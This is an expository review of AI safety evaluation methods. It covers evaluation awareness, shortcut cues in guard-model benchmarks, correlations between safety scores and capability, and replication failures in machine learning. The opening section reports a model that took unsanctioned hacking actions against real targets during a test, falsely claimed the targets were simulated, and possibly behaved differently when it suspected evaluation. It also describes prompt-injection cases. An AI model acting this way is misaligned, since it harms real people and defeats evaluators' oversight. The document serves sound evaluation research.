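Recognising a test can also give a model a reason to behave worse. In July 2026, AISI ran Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had live internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of the 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

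In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated as part of the evaluation, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. This makes it hard to accept its stated belief that the targets were simulated as the full explanation for its actions. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

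Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. This is sensible for agents that can reach real systems, because an agent that wrongly believes nobody will be hurt is dangerous. It is less clearly sensible for scenarios that really are fictional, where Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play still apply.

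Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to awareness of being evaluated.

### The comparison that could settle it

Evaluators could separate the two explanations, as with the confounders in lie detectors, by running an older and a newer model on the same scenarios with and without the signs of a test. If the newer model's rate stays low when it no longer suspects a test, the improvement comes from training. If its rate climbs back towards the older model's, much of the improvement came from recognising the test. Only comparing runs in which a model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't would provide much weaker evidence, because the scenarios that look artificial may also offer less temptation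 to misbehave.

They would also have to confirm that the change worked, because a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still suspect one. Steering can also damage a model. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B returned empty replies at some settings, which a careless scorer could count as good behaviour. Steering with random directions of the same strength would help to rule this out, and using several probes built from different prompts would guard against the problem Noël found. For edited scenarios, someone has to check that the more realistic version still offers the same opportunity to misbehave.

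The other natural comparison is with behaviour in real use, some of which developers already monitor. A model has less reason to suspect a test there, but serious opportunities to misbehave may be rare, and a monitor can miss the cases that matter most. A low rate of misbehaviour in real use would therefore need to come with estimates of how often the model had the chance to misbehave and what share of misbehaviour the monitor would have caught.

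## Surface cues and general capability in agent-safety benchmarks

AI agents act through tools, which are functions they can call to send an email, edit a file or move money. Agent-safety benchmarks test whether agents use these tools safely. Some put an agent in a simulated workplace and record what it does. Others test a guard model, a second model that decides whether to block a request or an action.

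Suppose a user asks an agent to find a free hour on Tuesday and invite a colleague to a meeting. The agent reads the calendar, then proposes calling a tool named "send_email" with the colleague's address and a short invitation. The guard receives the request, the history and the proposed call, and should allow the call. But it should block the call if the agent is about to email the calendar to a stranger who hid an instruction in a calendar entry. Hiding instructions in material that an agent will read is called prompt injection. Both cases use the same tool, so a good guard can't base its decision on the tool's name.

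Demirkiran and Ernstberger looked for surface cues in two sets of labelled steps that *ToolSafe* (2026) had introduced along with a guard called TS-Guard. One set comes from AgentDojo, which tests resistance to prompt injection, and the other from AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks for users.

### Tool names and the "always unsafe" rule

The AgentDojo set has 1,220 steps from four domains, 352 of them unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger built a lookup table that records whether each tool's steps in the training data were mostly safe or mostly unsafe. The table gives every new step its tool's usual label, or the most common label overall if the tool wasn't in the training data.

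They scored the table with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged steps that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe steps that are flagged). The table scored 0.901 when the training and test steps came from the same domains, which was possible because 40 of the 51 tools only ever had one label. When the test steps came from a domain left out of training, F1 fell to 0.495, barely above the 0.448 from labeling every step unsafe.

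Only 17.3% of the steps used a tool that also appeared in another domain, and the table labeled all the other steps safe. Even among the 211 steps with familiar tools, it labeled 201 unsafe. A guard fine-tuned on such data could do well on a mixed test by learning tool names, then fail when a customer connects new tools. Testing on a domain absent from the training data would reveal this.

The AgentHarm set has a simpler problem. Let *p* be the share of steps that are unsafe. A rule that calls every step unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision of *p*, so

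$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Of the 731 steps, 525 (71.8%) are unsafe, so a rule that labels every step unsafe gets an F1 of 0.836. TS-Guard's F1 of 0.902 looks much less impressive beside that score. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe steps and its accuracy on safe ones, is only 0.5.

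The F1 score also depends on whether each step or each interaction counts as one case. The set's 72 harmful interactions average 7.3 steps each, while its 125 harmless ones average fewer than two, so counting every step equally gives the harmful interactions most of the weight.

| | Each step counts equally | Each interaction counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Share unsafe | 71.8% | 36.5% |
| "Always unsafe" rule, F1 | 0.836 | 0.535 |
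| TS-Guard, F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| TS-Guard, balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |

When each interaction counts equally, TS-Guard's F1 falls by 0.18 and the rule's F1 falls by 0.30, so the guard's lead grows. The guard's F1 falls because the mix of cases changes, while its ability to separate safe from unsafe steps stays about the same or improves slightly. Which weighting to use depends on whether a developer's claim is about steps or whole tasks.

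There is also direct evidence that TS-Guard uses more than the tool's name. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found 16 groups of steps in which every step made the same call with the same arguments, but some steps were safe and others unsafe. TS-Guard gave the unsafe steps a higher average risk score than the safe ones in 11 groups and the same average score in the other five.

The F1 problem affects other benchmarks too. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of agent behaviour. Calling all 571 records unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records, yet its F1 was only 0.702. As with the idle agent in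 τ-bench, the score from calling every record unsafe should be reported alongside the models' scores.

### What happens when the cue changes

Demirkiran and Ernstberger edited 64 AgentDojo steps, half of them safe, to test whether guards use such cues. AgentDojo encloses planted text in tags containing the word "information". These tags appear in the history of every unsafe step and 37% of the safe ones. One edit renamed the tags to describe the text as untrusted external content. Another replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. A third made both changes.

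A fourth edit, the formatting placebo, changed only the spacing of the data file that contained the step. Some guards give different answers to the same input on different runs, and trivial layout changes may also affect them. The placebo shows how much variation to expect in their answers when nothing relevant has changed. The researchers ran each version three times, mixing the order of the runs so that any drift in the service over time would affect all versions.

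When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was prompted to act as a guard, its blocking rate fell by 8.33 percentage points with the renamed tags and rose by 11.46 points with the coded tool names. The placebo lowered the rate by 1.56 points, and both effects remained after the researchers subtracted that change. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so only its false alarms changed. It blocked about 53% of the safe steps in their original form, 36% with renamed tags and 76% with coded tool names.

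The blocking rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed by 0.00 points with the renamed tags and by only 1.04 points with the coded names. A compressed copy of TS-Guard changed its decision on three of the 64 steps when the tags changed. The researchers chose Haiku because, of the guards they screened, its decisions were the most strongly associated with the tags, so its results are a poor guide to how sensitive guards are in general.

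The experiment was necessary because the screening results alone could not show whether the tags caused the blocking. Steps with the tags also differ from the others in their requests and histories. In screening, Haiku blocked 74% of safe steps with the tags and 0.4% of those without them. Luna had a gap of 10 points, but renaming the tags made no difference to it.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they are not calling these benchmarks broken. The tags mark text that came from outside, which is relevant to the risk of prompt injection. A tool's name can also be relevant, since deleting a file is usually riskier than reading one. The edits may also have changed the meaning of the steps, because the new tags warn about the text more clearly than the old ones, and a tool with a meaningless name might reasonably make a guard more cautious. No independent human judges checked that the right answers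 stayed the same. The results show that a benchmark's wording can change a guard's measured accuracy, in Haiku's case from 73% to 82% or 62%, but they don't show that the guard was wrong to respond to the wording.

### Keywords that make guards overreact

Guards that screen text have similar weaknesses. In the training data of WildGuard, a widely used guard, safe prompts tend to be questions and harmful ones tend to be instructions. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) found in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that question marks and words such as "what" and "how" were among the strongest signs of a safe label. They then gave WildGuard and another guard, NemoGuard, meaningless lists of words common in harmful training prompts. The lists contained no requests, but the guards generally blocked more of them as the lists got longer, and blocked them more often than lists of random words.

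It is less clear how much this matters on ordinary benchmarks. Tasawong and colleagues tested six guards on six benchmarks and attributed WildGuard's uneven precision to differences in keywords. Its precision was 98% on XSTest, where safe prompts use much the same words as those in its training data, and 40% on OR-Bench, where they don't. But its precision was 69% on JailbreakBench, whose safe prompts contain even fewer of those words. OR-Bench also contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and most of the other guards had low precision there too.

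The researchers tried to remove the keyword effect by shuffling each prompt's words, running WildGuard on the shuffled prompt, and subtracting part of that output from the output for the original prompt. At full strength, reducing the effect of "harmful" words raised average precision from 69% to 75% but cut recall from 94% to 86%. A higher threshold for blocking would produce a similar trade-off, so this correction may not have made the guard better at understanding prompts.

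Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defences against prompt injection using only harmless inputs. The guard ProtectAIv2 blocked 13.8% of ordinary safe prompts and 53.9% of safe prompts containing words common in attacks. LakeraGuard blocked 9.1% and 58.5%, respectively. The paper attributes differences of this size to inserting a single word, but the two sets contain different prompts.

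Its other test is fairer because it removes the suspicious words from the same prompts. ProtectAIv2's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words caused most of its extra false alarms. LakeraGuard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about those prompts must explain most of its false alarms.

A question's position in a prompt can also affect whether a model refuses it. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. The original model refused 4% of the second. The higher refusal rate may be a side effect of training a model to ignore instructions planted in later text.

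Training labels can also teach a guard to associate a style of reply with safety. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were labeled "unharmful". Probes can also rely on surface cues. *The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports that the AUROC of probes for unsafe prompts fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after an edit to the prompts' vocabulary. A score so far below 0.5 suggests that the edited prompts contained cues for the wrong class.

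### Correlation with general capability

A benchmark with no obvious surface cues may still measure something other than safety. To find out whether safety scores mostly reflect general ability, researchers can compare many models. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models:

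$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_{j} w_j z_{ij}$$

Here *z* is model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j*, and *w* is that benchmark's weight. The resulting number captured 70.8% of the variation in the capability scores. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this number and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
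|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, when the text gives the answer | Answering without bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, when the text doesn't give the answer | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
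| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that about half of the safety benchmarks they examined track capability closely. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capability as progress on safety. WMDP is not a problem by this standard, because more capable models get worse scores, but a strong negative correlation is as much a sign that a test measures capability as a positive one. WMDP's correlation with capability is −0.88, so ranking models by WMDP comes close to reversing their capability ranking, which is unsurprising for a test of scientific knowledge.

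The weaker correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as low, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7. Related models also tend to have similar scores, which makes the effective sample smaller.

### Whether capability can make a model safer

A safety benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure what it is meant to measure. Children's heights correlate strongly with their ages, but a tape measure still measures height. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions because it knows more facts, in which case a better TruthfulQA score reflects a real improvement in truthfulness.

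Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They say that if a benchmark captures a real safety property and tracks capability, the property will probably improve as models do, so safety researchers should work on something else. They also point out that overall risk may still rise, because models also gain knowledge useful for weapons. But elsewhere they say that a high correlation indicates a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". A safety property that grows with capability would also produce a high correlation. The correlation does undermine a developer's claim that safety work improved a score, if a more capable model would have scored better without that work.

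Some metrics can be split to separate a safety property from general capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested. But the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. The square root of the calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. Better calibration and better accuracy are both desirable, and splitting the score shows which one improved.

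For other properties, researchers can compare models of similar capability. Wang and colleagues used two exam-style tests, MMLU and GPQA, to measure capability, then removed the part of each model's safety ranking that capability predicted. After this adjustment, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test across 19 models, though the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.97 when they resampled the models by developer. AgentHarm therefore seems to measure something that exam knowledge doesn't explain. They caution that AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure compliance with harmful requests, so the result isn't evidence of safety in general.

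The relationship between capability and safety also varies with the behaviour and the models tested. In the same study, more capable models did worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models but only −0.16 across 40. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. These results are evidence against safety scores always rising with capability, but they don't answer the criticism of benchmarks whose scores do.

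Low capability can also improve an agent's safety score. AgentHarm, for example, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit, the small Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm safety score (0.89), but it recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, the lowest share in the group.

### When safety benchmarks disagree

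If agent-safety benchmarks measured one general property, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, tested 12 models on four benchmarks: AgentHarm; AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which both cover prompt injection; and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet targets. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. It was 0.10 across the 11 models with complete results. Four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks showed no sign of agreement.

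The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks because InjecAgent barely distinguished between the models. Ten of the 11 had an attack success rate of zero, and the other failed one case in 50.

The AgentDojo results are also strange. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every injection on InjecAgent, but attacks on them had a 100% success rate on AgentDojo. Grok 4.20, the least safe of the 11 models on the other three benchmarks, was the safest on AgentDojo. Li, Fung and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo results are genuine because models ranked similarly across its simulated workplaces, but a scoring error that affected every workplace would produce the same consistency.

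The AgentDojo scale may have been reversed by mistake, since the paper calculates attack success as one minus a security score. Calculated from the published scores, with tied models sharing a rank, W is about 0.19, but it rises to about 0.56 if the AgentDojo ranking is reversed. This doesn't show that the scale was reversed, but the AgentDojo scores should be checked before anyone relies on the finding of low agreement.

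Wang and colleagues' audit provides separate evidence that the benchmarks rank models differently, and shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Across 18 models, there was almost no correlation (0.02) between AgentHarm performance and how many safe records a model recognised in R-Judge. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between refusing harmful tasks and judging harmless ones correctly. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

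Benchmarks can disagree and still all be valid. An agent can refuse harmful requests from its user, which AgentHarm tests, and still be easy to fool with planted text, which AgentDojo tests, so there is no particular reason to expect their scores to agree. A developer therefore can't substitute one score for another or choose a model by a single "safety" figure.

Low agreement is more worrying between benchmarks that are supposed to measure the same thing. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by concept. Model rankings on safety benchmarks in the same group were often only weakly correlated. Desai and colleagues note that the benchmarks' makers may have had different but reasonable ideas of a concept such as bias.

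They found stronger reason to doubt BBQ's accuracy score, which is supposed to measure bias but correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits Ren and colleagues' finding that BBQ scores correlate highly with capability only on the questions whose answers are in the text. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

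A larger sample of models can show which benchmarks measure similar things. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with 134 models. A single underlying factor explained 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%. One of the three is how strictly a model refuses. Stricter models tend to score higher on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, and lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. Strictness was almost unrelated to the factor behind TruthfulQA scores. An average over all eight benchmarks could hide how often strict models refuse harmless requests.

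## How often evaluation claims fail: reviews and replications

Famous debunkings are poor evidence of how often evaluation claims fail. Researchers tend to re-test prominent or suspicious results. Tramèr and colleagues, for example, did not pick their thirteen image defences at random. Re-tests that confirm a result also attract less attention. To estimate a failure rate, researchers need to choose claims by a rule that doesn't depend on how doubtful they look, then apply the same check to all of them. The studies that come closest to this are mostly from outside AI safety.

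### Old methods with equal tuning

Most machine-learning methods have settings that researchers tune by trying different values and keeping those that work best. A new method can seem better than an old one just because researchers tuned only the new one.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, looked for this problem in recommender systems, which suggest items such as films to users. They searched four conference series for full-length papers from 2015 to 2018 that used deep learning to rank items, and found 18. If the code or data wasn't public, they wrote to the authors and waited 30 days. They could reproduce seven.

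They ran those seven methods with the settings that the original papers reported as best. For comparison, they ran several simple methods, trying 35 combinations of settings for each one that needed tuning. One simple method recommends items similar to those a user already likes. Another, which needs no tuning, recommends the most popular items to everyone.

| Deep-learning method | Result against the simple methods |
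|---|---|
| CMN | Lost on all three datasets, on one of them only to the most popular items |
| MCRec | Lost on every measure |
| CVAE | Won only with lists of 100 or more suggestions, and only on some datasets |
| CDL | Won only with long lists, on two of four versions of the data |
| NeuMF | Lost on one dataset and won on the other, where a linear model from 2011 beat it |
| SpectralCF | Lost on all three datasets |
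| Mult-VAE | Won throughout, by 10% to 20% |

On the training and test data published with SpectralCF, its recall (the share of relevant items it found) was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. But popular items were far more common in that test data than a random division would make them. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues divided the data randomly, which is how the original paper said it had been divided, SpectralCF did about as well as recommending the most popular items.

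Even Mult-VAE only partly outperformed the linear model from 2011. On Netflix data, the two were almost equal on the measure used for tuning (0.3756 against 0.3745), although Mult-VAE had better recall.

Six of the seven reproducible methods (86%) therefore failed to beat simple ones consistently. Across all 18 papers, the failure rate could be anywhere from 33% to 94%, because the team couldn't reproduce the other 11. Some of the defeats were narrow. Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, extended the work to 12 reproducible methods and found that simple ones could beat 11 of them.

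Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found a similar pattern in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that a system can search for matches. They compared 13 loss functions (formulas that training tries to minimise) from 2006 to 2019, and tested one of them again with a special method for choosing training examples. Every method got the same network, 50 rounds of automated tuning on data separate from the test set, and ten final training runs.

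Many papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of contrastive loss, a method from 2006. In the equal comparison, with the outputs of four networks combined, contrastive loss was the most accurate method on photos of birds, where its closest match was the right species 68.1% of the time. The best newer methods beat it by 3.7 percentage points on cars and 3.1 on products, so there had been some progress, but far less than the papers claimed.

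Identical settings can also disadvantage a method. FastAP, one of the weakest methods in the comparison, caught up with the others on the bird photos when Musgrave and colleagues trained on batches of 256 images instead of 32.

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes a larger review from physics and engineering, in which McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. These equations describe things such as heat and fluid flow. Sixty of the papers (79%) under-reported how well the numerical methods performed.

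Language-model research has had the same problem. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others. The papers claimed that their methods improved reasoning, in some cases even with random rewards. In most of them, the model's reported score before training was well below the scores published by its developer or other evaluators. When evaluated correctly, the original model did better than the trained one in several cases. The seven papers had attracted a lot of attention on social media, so they are a selected sample too.

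A model may also score badly before training because it isn't familiar with the type of task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tested this by giving base models reinforcement learning on the benchmark. The first step used a single labelled example, and the second rewarded answers that matched the model's most common answer. This substantially narrowed the gap between the base models and existing versions trained to reason. The paper suggests that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity. But its procedure is also reinforcement learning, so it may have improved the base models' reasoning as well.

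### Data leakage

Leakage can make a score too high even when the baseline is fair. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define it as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome, caused by the way researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. They describe eight types in three groups:

- **Training and test data aren't separate.** Researchers may have no test set, process the two sets together, use both to choose the model's inputs, or leave copies of the same item in both.
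- **The model uses information it shouldn't have.** One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.
- **The test data don't match the claim.** They may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases such as borderline autism.

A 2023 survey found 22 papers reporting leakage in 17 fields, with 294 affected studies. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* has the latest count, from May 2024, of 41 papers covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies.

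A failure rate can be calculated for the 20 of 41 entries that also state how many studies the reviewers examined. Together, these reviewers found problems in 560 of 1,014 studies, or 55%. The rate ranged from 15% in a neuroimaging review to 100% in reviews of family relations and satellite imaging. One review of legal prediction accounts for 156 of the 560, and without it the overall rate is 48%.

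The 55% could be too high or too low for these fields as a whole. The list includes only reviews that found leakage, which pushes the rate up, but most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed some errors. The total of 648 is almost certainly too low. AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that medical fields may dominate the list because they put more effort into checking earlier work.

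Leakage doesn't always make a study's conclusion wrong, but it did in the case that Kapoor and Narayanan examined most closely. They reviewed 12 papers on predicting civil wars and found leakage in four, including every paper that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models had no substantial advantage. Reporting only that a third of the papers had failed would have hidden the failure of every claim that complex models were better.

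### What reviews of benchmarks count

Two large reviews examined language-model and safety benchmarks. The reviewers read the papers and recorded what each benchmark's makers had done, but did not re-run the tests.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts checked those and kept 445. One expert coded each paper, and a second person sorted the answers into standard categories. Two experts separately coded 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without publishing them at a conference, an omission that matters for AI safety.

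Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, searched preprints and machine-learning, language and ethics conferences for papers on safety benchmarks. They coded the papers in batches until they stopped finding new patterns, after about 160 papers, and continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each paper's coding. This method is good for finding the range of practices in a field, but it doesn't guarantee a representative sample, and the researchers describe their counts as indicative.

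| Feature | Share of benchmarks that have it | What is hard to judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of 445 | Whether the items fit the construct |
| A human baseline | 32.4% of 445 | How a score compares with what people can do |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of 445 | Whether two models really differ |
| Levels of severity | 17% of 210 | Whether the failures are minor or serious |
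| Definitions or measures based on an established framework, regulation or social standard | 38% of 210 | Whose idea of harm the benchmark uses |

Readers have less reason to trust the results of a benchmark that lacks one of these features, but the results could still be right. Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to be generally valid even though its makers had not analysed models' errors on it. A benchmark can have the main features and still contain a shortcut, as the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA did. The percentages therefore show how often benchmarks lack safeguards against error, not how often their results are wrong.

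Safety benchmarks may be worse than average in this respect. Gupta and colleagues looked up the nine benchmarks that Bean and colleagues classified under safety. Four had no definition of what they measured and eight had no human baseline. With only nine benchmarks, chance could explain the difference from the full set. It is also unclear what a human baseline would be for some safety tests, such as whether a model resists shutdown.

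Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 safety benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Even an accurate rate can be a poor guide to risk, because it ignores how serious each failure is and how often the situation comes up in real use. To illustrate the second problem, they multiplied a model's failure rate on a type of request by that type's share of real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 19% of sexual requests and 15% of requests involving violence or extremism. Sexual content is much more common in real conversations, so the estimated exposure was about 1.2% of queries for sexual content and 0.12% for violence or extremism. (One of the paper's tables swaps the refusal rates for these two categories.) The estimate assumes that real requests are as likely to get past the model as those in the benchmark.

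Running benchmarks can reveal problems that are not apparent from their papers. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge were especially likely to produce similar rankings. So a safety score may partly reflect how well a model suits the scoring method, even if the benchmark's concept is carefully defined.

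### Why the same mistakes recur

Weak baselines are the best-supported explanation, because the newer methods' advantages shrank or disappeared when researchers tuned the older methods properly. Weak baselines also spread from paper to paper. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores for older loss functions to a 2016 paper that had used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. Later authors kept citing those scores instead of running the methods themselves. In recommender research, several papers used NeuMF as a leading baseline, even though the 2011 linear model could outperform it.

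Differences in the network, as well as in tuning, can make a comparison unfair. Before any metric learning, one popular network found the right species for 41.1% of bird photos and another for 51.1%. A paper that switched from the first network to the second could gain several points without a better loss function.

The evidence about reused datasets is more mixed. Reuse can pass on old flaws and gives researchers many chances to fit their methods to the test. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused data from earlier ones. In metric learning, most papers had no separate data for tuning, so their authors made choices by looking at test results. Musgrave and colleagues corrected this problem and the weak baselines together, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

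In recommender research, by contrast, researchers used more than 20 public datasets, most of them in only one or two papers, so authors had plenty of freedom to choose data that suited their method. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 benchmarks in which 29 could barely separate the leading models. A benchmark's age may matter less than one might expect, since this was true of 55% of those more than five years old and 43% of those less than two years old.

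Rewards for novelty are a plausible cause of these errors, though the evidence is indirect. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues blame a culture in which beating existing methods on one or two datasets is often enough for publication. Kapoor and Narayanan cite research showing that papers whose results don't replicate tend to get more citations. Selective publication alone could produce many false claims without any dishonesty. Suppose 100 teams each invent a method exactly as good as the old one, and 20 of them happen to compare it with a badly tuned version of the old one. If journals publish only the apparent improvements, all 20 published claims will be wrong.

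Authors also usually test their own methods. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with prediction competitions, in which an outside organiser prepares the data and keeps the test set hidden until the end. They say leakage often occurs because researchers can see all the data while building a model. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found this kind of leakage in the code for MCRec and NeuMF, which used test results to decide how long to train. These cases show that self-testing gives authors opportunities for error, but they don't show how many errors independent testing would prevent.

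Independent testers can also have a stake in the result. A team that sets out to debunk a claim has more to publish if the claim fails, and it chooses the baselines and how thoroughly to tune them. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues reduced this problem by using the original authors' code, data and best settings, and by publishing their own.
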